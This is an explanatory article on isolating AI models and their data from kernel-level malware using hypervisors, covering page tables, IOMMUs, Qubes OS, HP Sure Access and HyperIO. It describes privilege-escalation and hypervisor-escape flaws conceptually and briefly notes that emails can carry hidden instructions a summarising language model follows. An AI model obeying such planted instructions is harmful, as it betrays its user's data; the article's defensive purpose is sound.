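# Running AI applications in hypervisor-isolated virtual machines to protect them from malware with kernel or administrator privileges

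## What kernel-level malware can do, and how a hypervisor can hold it off

A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines. It divides one physical computer into several simulated ones, each with its own operating system, and controls which memory and devices each can use. Cloud companies use hypervisors to rent a single server to many customers at once. The same separation can protect an AI application from malware. If the application and its model run in their own virtual machine, malware that has taken over another operating system on the same computer cannot reach their memory.

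Kernel-level malware is malicious code that runs with the full privileges of an operating system's kernel, the core that allocates memory, starts and stops programs and controls the hardware. Every program relies on the kernel, so an attacker who controls it can read and change programs such as a password manager, an antivirus scanner or a chatbot that runs a language model on a laptop. Encrypting an application's files gives limited protection, because the application has to decrypt its data in memory before it can compute with it, and the kernel can read that memory.

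### Privilege levels

Processors give the programs they run different privilege levels. On x86 chips, which Intel and AMD make, applications run in ring 3 and the kernel runs in the more privileged ring 0. Hardware support for virtualization added a separate division between root mode, where the hypervisor runs, and non-root mode, where guests run. A guest is the operating system and programs inside a virtual machine. It has its own ring 0 and ring 3, but certain instructions and events pass control to the hypervisor. Arm chips, which most phones use, call their privilege levels exception levels (ELs) and number them upwards from the application.

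| Layer | x86 | Arm | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Ring 3 | EL0 | Its own memory |
| Kernel | Ring 0 | EL1 | Every application on its system, and that system's drivers |
| Hypervisor | Root mode | EL2 | The memory and devices of every kernel above it |
| Firmware | Boot firmware and system management mode | EL3 | Startup, power and low-level security settings |

The administrator account (root on Linux) does not appear in the table because it is not a processor privilege. An administrator's program runs in ring 3 or EL0 like any other, but the kernel grants it requests that it refuses from ordinary users' programs. These include requests to load a driver, which is code that runs inside the kernel.

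### How malware climbs to the kernel

Malware usually starts with the privileges of whoever opened the attachment or installed the package. To gain more, it has to exploit a flaw, a step security researchers call local privilege escalation. GhostLock, which the firm Nebula Security disclosed in July 2026, is one example. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) traces the flaw to the code that Linux programs use to coordinate access to shared data. A mistake there leaves the kernel holding a pointer to memory it has already released, and an attacker can manipulate that pointer to run their own code with kernel privileges. The researchers went from a standard user account to root in about five seconds, and the attempt worked 97% of the time.

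On Windows, the last step often goes through a driver. Attackers load a legitimate, signed driver that has a flaw, then exploit the flaw to gain kernel-level power. Microsoft keeps a blocklist of such drivers, but Li (2026), in *Bring Your Own Trusted Caller (BYOTC)*, points out that some drivers are dangerous by design, because a security product may need one that can kill any process. Such a driver checks which program is making the request, so the attacker takes over a program the driver trusts. SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender's own driver* (2026) describes a technique that requires no software flaw. Check Point Research used a clean-up driver that ships with Microsoft's own antivirus to delete files and edit system settings from ring 0. Microsoft declined to treat this as urgent, reasoning that the attacker must already be an administrator. Nobody had seen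 that technique in a real attack, but Palmer (2026), in *New Ransomware Exploits Malicious Driver to Remove Security Protection*, reports on a ransomware family that installs a kernel driver to remove the victim's security software.

If Microsoft does not regard the step from administrator to kernel as a barrier that needs urgent defence, anyone protecting an AI application should assume that an attacker with administrator rights can also gain kernel privileges.

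Counts of patched flaws are only a rough guide to how often attackers can gain kernel or administrator privileges. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws on 13 October 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*) and about 1,090 more a month later (Childs, 2026, *The November 2026 Security Update Review*), but those totals cover Office, Exchange, Azure and many other products as well as the Windows kernel. Attackers were already exploiting only one flaw in each batch. By mid-October, the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2026.

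In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that validated 948 local privilege escalation flaws in the Linux kernel. AI agents built working root exploits for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw, according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of recorded vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000.

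OpenAI's system also wrote patches, but a patch protects only the machines that install it. Childs observes that AI is better at working backwards from a patch to the flaw than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software. Every fix therefore helps attackers against whoever is slow to update. It seems prudent to assume, when designing a system, that its kernel will at some point be compromised.

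### What the malware can take or alter

An AI application gives kernel-level malware more to work with than most programs do:

- Model weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model behaves. Malware can copy them from disk or memory, or change them so that the model gives wrong answers.
- Prompts and user data. These include the documents, recordings and screenshots that a user hands to the model, the history of past conversations, and the working state that the model keeps in memory while it composes an answer.
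- Outputs, which malware can replace on their way to the screen or to the next program. A fraud detector that always returns "no fraud" is worse than none.
- Access tokens, the credentials with which the application logs in to a mailbox, a code repository or a paid model in the cloud. A stolen token often works from the attacker's own computer until it expires or someone revokes it.
- Tool calls, the structured requests by which an AI agent has other software send a message, run a command or make a payment. Malware can change the recipient, insert a call that the model never made, or feed the model a false result.

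Researchers have studied the weights most and found them poorly protected. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a survey by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of machine-learning apps did nothing to protect their models, and models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined 1,137 artifacts in Core ML, Apple's format for models that run on the device, and found that 368 stored their learned parameters in plaintext, which an attacker could get just by reading a file. The researchers also altered weights in place on a test device running iOS 26.1, then restored them. In *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine extracted the model from an Android service that detects sensitive images and found ways to make it miss them.

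These results need careful interpretation, because anyone can download an app and copy a plaintext model file out of it without kernel privileges, and a virtual machine on a victim's phone cannot make that model secret again. To keep a model secret, the developer would have to ship the weights encrypted and release the key only to an isolated environment that can use attestation, a signed statement rooted in hardware, to prove what software it has loaded. Kernel-level malware matters most for what is specific to the victim: their prompts, their tokens, and whether their copy of the model has been altered.

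Isolation also does not stop adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to fool the model. A crafted image, for example, enters the virtual machine as ordinary data. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* and found that about a third of the attack literature concerns adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers dealt with them.

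### Second-stage address translation

Computers divide memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. A program refers to its memory by virtual page numbers, and the kernel keeps page tables that map each virtual page to a physical one. Without a hypervisor, kernel-level malware can access another program's page by adding an entry for it to a page table.

With a hypervisor, the number that comes out of the kernel's table is not yet a real location. The processor looks it up a second time, in a table that the hypervisor controls, and only the second answer refers to actual memory. Intel calls these second tables extended page tables, AMD calls them nested page tables and Arm calls the process stage 2 translation. Take a toy computer with 700 pages of memory:

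| Owner | Page numbers its kernel uses | Real pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor, including its tables | none | 0–99 |
| Everyday system, now infected | 0–399 | 100–499 |
| AI application's virtual machine | 0–199 | 500–699 |

Suppose a browser on the everyday system reads its virtual page 7. The kernel's table maps page 7 to page 12, and the hypervisor's table for that system maps page 12 to real page 112, so the browser gets the contents of real page 112. The AI application keeps some of its weights in the page that its own kernel numbers 40, which is real page 540.

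The malware now tries to reach page 540 by rewriting the kernel's entry so that virtual page 7 maps to 540. The processor looks up 540 in the second table and finds nothing, because the everyday system's pages stop at 399. It abandons the access and passes control to the hypervisor. Next the malware tries 40, the number that the AI application's kernel uses. The processor still uses the everyday system's second table, which maps 40 to real page 140, so the malware only reaches memory it already had.

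The malware can't reach the second table either, because the table sits somewhere in real pages 0 to 99 and no entry available to the everyday system leads there. Only code in root mode or at EL2 can change the register that holds the table's location. So nothing the malware writes in its own tables can lead to real page 540.

This protection depends on the hypervisor never making a wrong entry in its table, and hypervisors have had flaws that let a guest break out. The second lookup also takes time. On a processor with four-level tables at both stages, a full translation can require 24 memory reads, compared with 4 without virtualization. Each of the four entries in the kernel's table takes four reads to locate and one to fetch, which makes 20, and the final address takes another four. Processors cache recent translations, so most accesses don't need these reads.

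A hypervisor can also monitor the kernel for signs of infection. *On the effectiveness of virtualization-based security* (Gadaleta, Strackx and colleagues, 2014) presents such a system, Hello Rootkitty. At startup it records checksums of kernel data that should never change, then rechecks some of them at a time when the guest switches between processes. The overhead was negligible, but detection may come too late if the kernel can still access the sensitive data. Malware can also restore the original values before the next check, or avoid changing them at all. Moving the AI application out of the infected system's memory avoids this reliance on detection.

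### Direct memory access

Page tables control which memory the processor's cores can read and write. Disks, network cards and graphics processors also move data to and from memory on their own, by direct memory access (DMA), because passing every byte through the processor would be slow. A driver gives the device an address and a length, and the device transfers the data.

Suppose the everyday system in the example controls the computer's solid-state disk directly. The malware cannot read page 540 itself, but it can order the disk to save the contents of page 540 to an empty block, then read that block like any other file. The disk treats 540 as a real address and doesn't use the kernel's table or the hypervisor's. The malware can also prepare a block of doctored weights and have the disk load it into page 540.

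The remedy is another piece of hardware, the IOMMU, which Arm calls an SMMU. It sits between the devices and memory and applies a separate table to each device's requests. If the hypervisor gives the disk the same mapping as the system that controls it, the disk's requests for 12 go to 112, and its requests for 540 fail because 540 has no mapping.

An IOMMU helps against kernel-level malware only if the hypervisor controls it. Operating systems often program the IOMMU themselves to contain faulty or malicious hardware, but that doesn't help when the kernel itself is compromised. The hypervisor must also set up the protections before any untrusted device or driver can start a transfer, including during boot. Some devices on the same internal switch can exchange data directly without going through the IOMMU, so hypervisors commonly assign such devices to a guest as a group.

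### Three ways to give a guest a device

An AI application can't be useful in complete isolation. It needs storage, usually a network, often a keyboard and a screen, and for larger models an accelerator (a GPU, a neural processing unit (NPU) or a similar chip that does most of the arithmetic). A virtual machine can use an emulated device, a paravirtual device or a physical device passed through to it, and the choice determines which parts of the system can see the data.

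With emulation, software outside the guest imitates a real device, such as an old Intel network card, closely enough that a standard driver works with it. Whenever the driver reads or writes one of the emulated card's registers, the processor stops running the guest while the software works out what a real card would have done. This is slow, and the software handles every byte in the form the guest sends it. On most computers, that software runs on the host, the operating system that manages the virtual machines.

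With a paravirtual device, the guest uses a driver written for virtual machines, most often to the virtio standard, and exchanges data with the host through queues in memory that both can read. If the hypervisor hides the rest of the guest's memory, the host can read only what the guest puts in those queues. The guest can encrypt disk blocks and network traffic before queueing them, though the host can still see their sizes and timing. Keyboards and screens are harder to protect, because an ordinary keyboard sends unencrypted keystrokes to whichever system drives it, and that system can record a password or prompt before the guest receives it.

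Passthrough gives a guest direct control of a physical device. The guest's own driver operates the device, the IOMMU confines the device's transfers to that guest's memory, and the host no longer handles the data. The device and its firmware still have access to all of the data unencrypted. An accelerator runs at close to full speed this way, but only one guest can use it at a time unless the chip supports partitioning. Weights and prompts may also remain in its memory unless someone wipes it before the next guest takes over.

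### Which way the wall faces

In the toy computer, the infected system and the AI application were both guests of a hypervisor that neither could tamper with. Most virtual machines on laptops and servers are set up differently. On Linux, the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the host's own kernel. That kernel manages a guest's memory as the memory of an ordinary process, and the guest's disk is typically a file on the host, so malware in the host kernel can read and change both. Encrypting the disk from inside the guest protects it only while the virtual machine is off, because the running machine keeps the key in memory, where the malware can read it.

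An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the guest. RamaLama, an open-source tool for running AI models in containers, can use this protection. Because containers share the host's kernel, *Supercharging AI isolation*, written by Red Hat engineers in July 2025, describes how to run each model in a "microVM" instead, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts in under a second. A library named libkrun creates the microVM using KVM, and the user only needs to add one option to the command that starts the model. If someone exploited a vulnerability in the model's environment, according to the article, "the blast radius would be contained within that specific microVM". At that time it worked only on Linux hosts and mainly for models running on the CPU, with GPU support still under development.

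A microVM is a sensible defence when a model file comes from an unknown source or several customers' models share one server, but it does not protect a model on an infected laptop. The host kernel starts the microVM, supplies its memory and holds its files, so malware in that kernel can read the weights and prompts about as easily as it could without the microVM.

There are three ways to deal with this. The simplest is to leave the host in charge but do nothing risky on it. Web browsing, email attachments and downloaded software all go into virtual machines, and the host has no network connection. Malware then lands in a guest, where the hypervisor isolates it from the host. Qubes OS, a desktop operating system, works like this. This approach offers no protection if malware does reach the host.

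Another way is to reduce the host's privileges by starting a small hypervisor beneath it. The hypervisor takes over the second-stage tables, so the host can still schedule work and drive devices but can no longer read certain memory. Gadaleta and colleagues describe an early design of this kind, TrustVisor, which hides the sensitive part of an application from the operating system that runs the rest. Google's pKVM does something similar on Android for whole virtual machines, by removing the host's access to each page it gives to a protected virtual machine. The advantage is a smaller trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A general-purpose kernel has millions of lines of code, too many to make reliably secure, whereas a small hypervisor may be short enough for its developers to verify mathematically.

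Malware that controls the demoted host could still tamper with the hypervisor on disk before the computer next starts. TrustVisor counters this with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records a measurement of each piece of software as it loads and releases stored secrets only if the measurements match the expected values. A modified hypervisor would start, but it would not get the keys. There is no comparable defense if the malware freezes the machine or keeps the AI application from running, so the design protects secrecy and integrity but not availability.

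The remaining method is to have the processor shut out the hypervisor as well. In a confidential virtual machine, the chip encrypts or isolates the guest's memory, so the hypervisor can start and stop the guest but cannot read its memory. This suits customers who rent a server and cannot control what the cloud operator runs on it, though they must then trust the chip's maker instead of the operator's software.

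## Qubes OS: AI tools in a virtual machine of their own

Qubes OS is a free desktop operating system, available since 2012, that runs applications in separate virtual machines called qubes. One qube might hold a user's e-mail, another their banking and another a language model. All the windows appear on the same desktop, with coloured borders showing which qube each comes from. The hypervisor is Xen, which runs directly on the hardware, beneath every operating system on the computer.

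### How Qubes divides the computer

When the computer starts, Xen first launches an administrative virtual machine named dom0. It runs the desktop, manages the screen and disk, and starts and stops the other qubes. Dom0 can also read the memory of every qube, so Qubes keeps it away from anything an attacker might control. It has no network connection, and users are not supposed to browse the web or open documents there. It receives updates through another qube and checks their signatures before installing them.

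Attackers often get in through the drivers for network cards and USB devices, because these drivers process data from outside the computer. Qubes OS runs them in virtual machines of their own, using a Xen feature called driver domains (Qubes OS, 2024). By default, a qube called sys-net controls the network card and another, sys-usb, controls the USB ports. The IOMMU confines each device's transfers to the memory of the qube that controls it. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the Wi-Fi driver therefore gains control of sys-net but not of dom0. Another qube, sys-firewall, filters the traffic between sys-net and the user's own qubes.

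Some qubes, including sys-net and sys-usb, also need a program called QEMU to imitate parts of a PC's hardware. For each of these qubes, Qubes runs QEMU in a small helper virtual machine called a stub domain, so that exploiting a flaw in QEMU does not give an attacker direct access to dom0.

The user decides how to divide everything else. Joanna Rutkowska, who founded the project, described her own setup in *Partitioning my digital life into security domains* (Rutkowska, 2011). Her work qube held her e-mail and encryption keys and could connect only to her work mail server. She did work-related browsing in a second qube and anything untrusted in a third. An AI assistant benefits from Qubes only if its user makes similar choices. If the assistant shares a qube with a web browser, malware that takes over that qube also compromises the assistant.

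### Malware in the mail qube

Suppose a user has one qube for e-mail, named mail, and another, named model, that holds a language model and the confidential documents it works on. The model qube has no network connection. Malware arrives in an attachment in the mail qube.

Qubes OS can open every attachment in a disposable qube, which the project recommends for people worried about malicious attachments. Malware in an attachment would then have access to little besides that attachment, and closing the window would delete the qube. But suppose the user opens the attachment in the mail qube instead.

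The malware in the mail qube needs no exploit to gain root, because standard qubes let any program become root without a password. It loads code into the qube's kernel, reads every message and steals the token for the mailbox. Malware can read the e-mail even without root, so the designers of Qubes rely on the boundary around the qube rather than on a root password. Most qubes take their system files from a shared template that they cannot alter, so a restart undoes any changes to those files, but it does not remove malware installed in the user's home directory.

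Next the malware tries to reach the model qube's memory, but as in the toy computer, the mail qube's second-stage tables contain no entry for those pages. The malware can't use DMA either, because the mail qube controls no physical device. Its disk is paravirtual, and the dom0 software that serves it gives access only to the mail qube's own storage. The malware can attack sys-firewall and sys-net over the network, and from there other qubes that use the same connection. Qubes OS's *Security-critical code* acknowledges that a compromised network qube could attack the qubes connected to it. This doesn't expose the model qube, which isn't connected to a network qube.

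The malware can still request access through qrexec, a system that lets one qube request a service from another, such as receiving a file. A policy that the user can edit determines whether dom0 allows the request, refuses it or prompts the user. For file copies, dom0 normally shows a dialogue box. Malware can make the box appear but cannot click on it, because the box belongs to dom0.

The hypervisor doesn't block an infected file if the user approves the copy or unknowingly copies the file across. The file is harmless until a program in the model qube opens it. If that program has a flaw, the malware can run there and read the weights and documents, but it has no network connection for sending them out. Pasting text is also risky, because an e-mail might contain a command that the user pastes into a terminal, or hidden instructions that the language model follows when asked for a summary.

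None of these barriers matters if malware gets into dom0. It could then read every qube's memory, record the screen and rewrite the policy.

### Files, clipboard, screen and network

Dom0 has the power to read everything, but it does not handle all data in normal use:

| Path | Route | Where the data is readable |
|---|---|---|
| File copy | Directly between two qubes, after dom0 approves | The two qubes |
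| Clipboard | One qube to dom0, then to another qube | The two qubes and dom0 |
| Screen and keyboard | Between a qube and dom0 | That qube and dom0, plus sys-usb for a USB keyboard |
| Network | A qube to sys-firewall, then sys-net | All three, unless the qube encrypts its traffic |
| Disk | Between a qube and dom0 | That qube and dom0 |

Each qube has its own clipboard, and dom0 keeps a shared one. The user presses one key combination to copy text to the shared clipboard and another to send it to the qube whose window is active. Malware in a third qube can't fetch the text. Qubes OS has published bulletins about flaws in this mechanism, including a leak between qubes in 2014 and timing attacks in 2015.

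Each qube draws its windows in its own memory and shares those pages with dom0, which adds the borders and displays the result. According to the Qubes OS project, this adds only about 2,500 lines of C code to dom0. Dom0 sends keystrokes to the qube with the active window. A USB keyboard is a weak point because its keystrokes pass through sys-usb, where malware could record prompts and passwords. Many laptops avoid this because their built-in keyboards connect to dom0 without USB.

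Qubes OS's *QSB-118* (2026) describes a flaw in a routine copying tool that let a compromised qube run any command in dom0. When a user copies a file from dom0 to a qube, the qube sends back a confirmation that includes the name of the last file it received. If there was an error, dom0 put that name into a shell command that displayed a warning. A filter removed double quotation marks from the name but not other characters with a special meaning to the shell, so the qube could use the name to insert its own commands. The attack worked only if the user copied something from dom0 to the compromised qube. Copies between ordinary qubes were safe because their version of the tool displayed the warning without using a shell. All releases had the flaw until the project patched it in August 2026.

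### Giving a qube a graphics processor

By default, qubes have no graphics acceleration, so a language model has to run on the CPU. Dom0 uses the graphics processor for the desktop. To share it, dom0 would have to pass commands from untrusted qubes to a graphics driver, which is much larger than those 2,500 lines of display code. A flaw in that driver could give a qube control of the whole computer.

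The alternative is passthrough, which normally means having two graphics processors, one for dom0 and one for the qube. *Secure AI Inference with Qubes OS*, a guide posted on the project's forum in March 2026, sets out the procedure for Ollama, a program that runs language models and answers requests from other programs:

1. Tell dom0 to ignore the second graphics card and its built-in audio device, then restart. Attaching a card that dom0 is still using will crash the system.
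2. Create a standalone qube with its own kernel. The guide gives it 16 GB of memory, eight virtual processors and 100 GB of storage, since many models take up around 20 GB.
3. Attach the card to the qube and install the manufacturer's driver and Ollama.
4. Write a policy in dom0 that lets chosen qubes connect to Ollama's port through qrexec.
5. Remove the qube's network connection. The guide's author does this after setting everything up, and qrexec continues to work without it.

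Step 4 opens a path into the model's qube. Ollama does not ask for a password by default, and its interface accepts prompts as well as commands to delete and replace models. If the user lets the mail qube use the model to summarise messages, malware in the mail qube can tamper with the model without exploiting a flaw in Xen. The malware still can't read documents in the model's qube unless the software that answers requests can access them or has an exploitable flaw.

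Passthrough also adds the graphics driver and the card's firmware to the model's trusted computing base, and the security of the rest of the computer depends on Xen programming the IOMMU correctly. At least nine of the project's bulletins between October 2019 and January 2024 concern passthrough or the IOMMU. A default installation already has this risk because it passes through its network card and USB controllers, and a graphics card adds one more complicated device.

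One Xen flaw from July 2026 affected standalone qubes with their own kernels, such as the one in the guide, but only if Qubes could move memory in and out of them as needed. The guide happens to turn that feature off. Moving a graphics card between qubes can also cause problems. In *Secure AI Inference with Qubes OS*, a user with an Nvidia 4060 reports that the first qube to use the card loads firmware onto it, and that this firmware stays there until the computer is completely off. The user mentions this as a possible cause of crashes, but it also means the next qube doesn't get a clean card, so it seems safest to reserve the card for one qube.

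### What users and developers report

Several people got the setup working, often after some trouble. The guide, which its author made with a language model, left out the step of attaching the card, and a number of readers had to work that out themselves. One user's qube stopped responding until they installed a different Nvidia driver. Another said the driver crashed on every second restart. *Ollama (or Llama.cpp) with GPU Passthrough*, an undated post, describes a model that never finished loading in a qube, although the same hardware worked under ordinary Linux. Contributors to *Running Local AI Models on Qubes OS* discuss using the CPU instead, which one of them calls "stable but slower". These are anecdotes from enthusiasts, and people who gave up early may never have posted.

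Some users also run AI agents. In the guide's setup, the model runs in one qube and an agent in another, where the agent has root access and can configure the system. Separating them limits damage to other qubes but doesn't protect the agent's own data. The agent remembers personal details and has used them to answer questions about investments. If its qube has network access, malware there could send those details out, even though the model is offline.

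The developers know that graphics acceleration is a problem. *Results of Qubes OS User Survey 2026* (Marczykowska-Górecka, 2026), based on 1,855 responses, 1,322 of them from current users, concludes that graphics acceleration is "sorely needed". Over 60% of current users described themselves as IT professionals, yet one of the survey's main findings is that Qubes "can be extremely annoying to configure". Compatible hardware is also getting more expensive. A design that needs two graphics processors and a hand-written policy is unlikely to spread far beyond Qubes's current, mostly technical users.

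### How often Xen has needed repair

The Xen Project publishes a security advisory when it discloses a flaw, and Qubes publicly tracks which advisories affect it. De Gregorio (2026) reports in *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* that 113 of the 464 advisories tracked from 14 March 2011 to 27 January 2026 (24%) affected Qubes. The 113 exclude advisories that threaten only denial of service, such as letting an attacker crash the computer.

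The share used to be much lower. In March 2017, Qubes OS's *Xen Security Advisory (XSA) Tracker* (2017) listed 17 of 203 advisories as affecting Qubes, or about 8%. If the project has not reclassified older advisories since, 96 of the next 261 (37%) affected Qubes, about eleven a year. Part of the increase comes from processor flaws that let one program infer another's data, a class of attack that researchers first disclosed in 2018. De Gregorio attributes 23 of the project's first 109 bulletins to such flaws and related processor updates. Of the 109, 87 stemmed from Xen, processors or other outside components, and the other 22 from Qubes' own code.

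Many Xen security advisories don't affect Qubes because it disables or does not use the features involved. Qubes's July 2026 announcements covered 13 advisories, nine of which did not affect it. Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-07-28* (2026) shows that six of those nine involved such features.

Qubes originally relied mainly on paravirtualization, in which Xen checks each guest's page tables in software. Between 2015 and 2017 the project issued four bulletins about critical flaws in that code, and in 2018 version 4.0 switched most qubes to hardware second-stage translation. This removed one source of flaws, but Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 110* (2026) describes a flaw in how Xen used the newer mechanism on Intel computers. Processors keep copies of parts of the second-stage tables in a cache. Xen could release the memory that had held part of a table before clearing the cache, so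 for a moment the processor might follow entries that led to another qube's pages. In the toy computer, the infected system could briefly have reached page 540.

More flaws followed in 2026. In July, Qubes OS's *QSB-116* (2026) disclosed that Xen could check a qube's permission to copy one page of memory and then copy a different one. In November, The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026) reported two flaws that let a malicious guest read and change the memory of any other guest, including dom0. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Xen* (2026), a French government advisory, lists as affected all unpatched versions after 4.6, which dates from 2015. Duggan (2026), in *A Xen Flaw Found by Anthropic's Claude Lets One Guest VM Read*, credits the discovery to an AI model. Later that month, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-119783*, Xen disclosed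 another case in which a guest could keep using memory after Xen had reassigned it. By then Qubes OS's security bulletins had reached number 125, with 16 published in 2026 compared with three in 2025.

The jump probably reflects more searching, because flaws that had been in Xen for a decade were just as dangerous in 2025. De Gregorio warns that advisories count the flaws that have become public, not how many exist or how often they have been exploited. The low count in 2025 was therefore weak evidence that Xen was secure. A separate qube still protects the model considerably better than an ordinary desktop, where any one of the 948 Linux flaws from OpenAI's run might let malware reach it. Malware in the mail qube can reach the model only through a flaw in Xen or Qubes' own tools, or through a mistake by the user.

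It also needs to act before the user updates. In five bulletins that De Gregorio checked, patches were available for testing on the day of publication and were due to reach ordinary users about two weeks later. Xen updates take effect only after a restart. AI can help attackers work backwards from a patch to the flaw, so users with sensitive material in a qube have good reason to install security updates from the testing channel rather than wait two weeks.

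## HP Sure Access Enterprise: keyboard, screen and network of a protected virtual machine

Unlike Qubes, which replaces Windows as the computer's main operating system, the commercial product HP Sure Access Enterprise leaves Windows in place. It runs a sensitive application beside Windows in a protected virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor hides even from Windows. HP made it for administrators who log in to important servers from their everyday PCs, not for AI. It handles only connections to remote systems, through a web browser, a remote desktop or a command line, so it cannot protect a language model that runs on the PC itself. But people who send prompts to a model on a server have the same problem as those administrators, because everything they type and read passes through a PC that may be infected.

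### From Bromium to HP

The technology comes from Bromium, a company founded in 2011 by people who had worked on Xen, the hypervisor in Qubes. *Hypervisor Security, Presentation by Ian Pratt* (Morales, 2018) lists Bromium's AX as the fourth hypervisor that co-founder Ian Pratt had built, starting with Xen. Bromium's first products opened web pages and attachments in disposable virtual machines to trap any malware inside. *Bromium Announces Protected App for Hardware-Isolated Security* (Kerner, 2018) explains that Protected App instead ran the sensitive application in the virtual machine, on the assumption that the Windows outside it was already infected. HP later bought Bromium, and Sure Access Enterprise is the successor to Protected App.

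Both products are meant to replace a second PC. Organisations often give administrators a separate computer for sensitive work, which is secure but expensive and awkward. *Introducing Bromium Protected App* (Becan, 2018) describes the alternative as "like having two PCs in one", with a shared screen and keyboard. Sharing them is difficult because something has to decide which system receives each keystroke, and if Windows makes that decision, malware in the Windows kernel can make it too.

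### Getting beneath an installed Windows

Windows normally takes control of the processor when the PC starts, so a hypervisor that is to restrict Windows has to get there first. HP lists four things that the product relies on in its datasheet: Intel's virtualization features (VT-x), Intel's IOMMU (VT-d), Secure Boot, which makes the firmware reject unsigned startup software, and a Trusted Platform Module. The datasheet does not explain how they work together. Kiperberg and Zaidenberg (2023), in *HyperIO*, published the full startup sequence of an academic hypervisor with a similar aim:

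1. The firmware loads the hypervisor from the disk before it loads Windows.
2. The hypervisor reserves a block of memory for itself and hides it from Windows and from devices.
3. It fetches its private key from the Trusted Platform Module, which withholds the key if anyone has altered the hypervisor or the startup order.
4. It starts Windows inside a virtual machine. Windows runs much as before, but no longer in root mode.

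HP's hypervisor probably starts in a similar way, though it also has to run other virtual machines next to Windows. It can conflict with other software that needs to run in the same position. Some HP business PCs have a small hypervisor in their firmware, and HP warns in a support note that a PC with both hypervisors will prompt the user to restart every time it starts. HP advises turning off the firmware's protection until an update fixes the problem.

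### The protected paths

Malware can steal a password or a document by searching memory for it, which is called memory scraping. The second-stage tables protect the virtual machine's memory from this, and VT-d prevents the same theft by DMA. Intel says VT-d also provides interrupt remapping, which lets the hypervisor control which virtual machine receives a device's signals. HP says that the product also protects the processor's state. When the processor switches from the protected virtual machine to Windows, its registers may hold part of an encryption key, so the hypervisor has to save and clear them before Windows resumes.

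Malware could also alter the programs on the virtual machine's disk and wait for the user to start them. Bromium (2018) said that the disk was encrypted and that the host could not access it. Malware in the host also can't take the encryption key from memory, although it could with an ordinary virtual machine.

Malware can record what the user types (keylogging) or inject keystrokes, for example to enter commands in a session that an administrator has already opened. Bromium claimed that the host could neither read nor inject keystrokes in Protected App. HP says the product secures keyboard input, but its datasheet also refers to "keylogging and screen-capture obfuscation". Obfuscation usually means that malware can still capture something, but in a form that is hard to use. That would be a weaker guarantee than isolation, and HP does not specify where each applies.

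It is also unclear whether the display is protected from malware in Windows. According to Hirschberger's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in HP Wolf Security Controller*, which reports tests by the security firm SEC Consult, the protected application appears in its own window. If Windows assembled the final screen image, it would need that window's contents, and malware could take a screenshot. In Qubes, the trusted dom0 assembles the image. BetaNews' *HP uses virtual machine technology to secure sensitive data* quotes Pratt, by then HP's head of security for personal systems, as saying that malware in the desktop system "couldn't scrape the screen". HP does not explain in its datasheet how it prevents this. Companies can also require users to turn on HP's privacy screen, which guards against people looking over their shoulder.

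In a man-in-the-middle attack, malware reads or changes data traveling between the PC and the server. Bromium guarded against this with a VPN, an encrypted connection that starts inside the virtual machine. *Securing Apps When User Devices Are Compromised* (Becan, 2018) adds that the server should be on a separate network that users can reach only from the protected virtual machine. Otherwise someone could bypass the product by connecting from ordinary Windows.

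### A confidential prompt

Suppose a lawyer opens the protected browser and asks a remote AI service about a secret merger. Malware in the Windows kernel tries to read the prompt. It can't map the browser's memory, for the same reason the infected system in the toy computer couldn't reach page 540. It installs a keylogger, which records nothing if Bromium's description is accurate. It then tries to add a sentence to the prompt by injecting keystrokes, but the virtual machine should ignore them. If the malware alters the encrypted traffic, the server will detect the change and reject the traffic. If the malware takes a screenshot to capture the answer, the image will contain nothing readable if HP is right.

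Researchers have spent years studying the mechanisms that protect memory and network traffic, but the lawyer has to rely on HP's own claims about how well the keyboard and screen are protected.

Some risks remain even if every claim is true. The malware can block all the traffic. If the lawyer wants to ask about a contract stored in Windows, the malware can read the contract there, along with any answer the lawyer saves to Windows. It can also draw a convincing copy of the protected browser on the ordinary desktop and capture what the lawyer types into it. To detect this, the lawyer would need a sign that Windows cannot fake, such as the coloured borders that dom0 draws in Qubes. HP's datasheet does not list one. HP supports multi-factor authentication, which makes a stolen password less useful, but the lawyer may have typed the prompt into the fake window as well.

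### Trusted paths through a small hypervisor

A trusted path is a protected connection between a person and a program. In 2012, Zhou and colleagues described a general way to build one on ordinary PCs. A small hypervisor takes a device away from the operating system and reserves it for an isolated program, which operates the device with its own driver. This adds the driver to the trusted computing base, which is a particular problem for the screen because graphics drivers are so large.

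Kiperberg and Zaidenberg avoid most of that code in HyperIO by using old features that PCs still have. They assume an attacker who controls the Windows kernel but not the firmware. When the user needs to enter something confidential, HyperIO switches to a secure mode and turns on the keyboard's scroll lock light. Windows can't turn this light on or off, because the hypervisor overrides its commands, so a fake window can't imitate the signal.

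In secure mode, the hypervisor intercepts Windows whenever it tries to read a key press. It stores the real key in its own memory and gives Windows the code for an asterisk. For output, the hypervisor switches the screen to text mode, in which the display hardware draws characters directly from a small area of memory that Windows does not normally use. The hypervisor hides this area from Windows and writes its text there. If malware tries to access the area, the PC resets.

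This takes about 100 lines of code for the display, while a driver for the same simple display adapter has about 33,000. HyperIO has roughly 3,000 lines in total, while the researchers put a full hypervisor such as Xen at 600,000.

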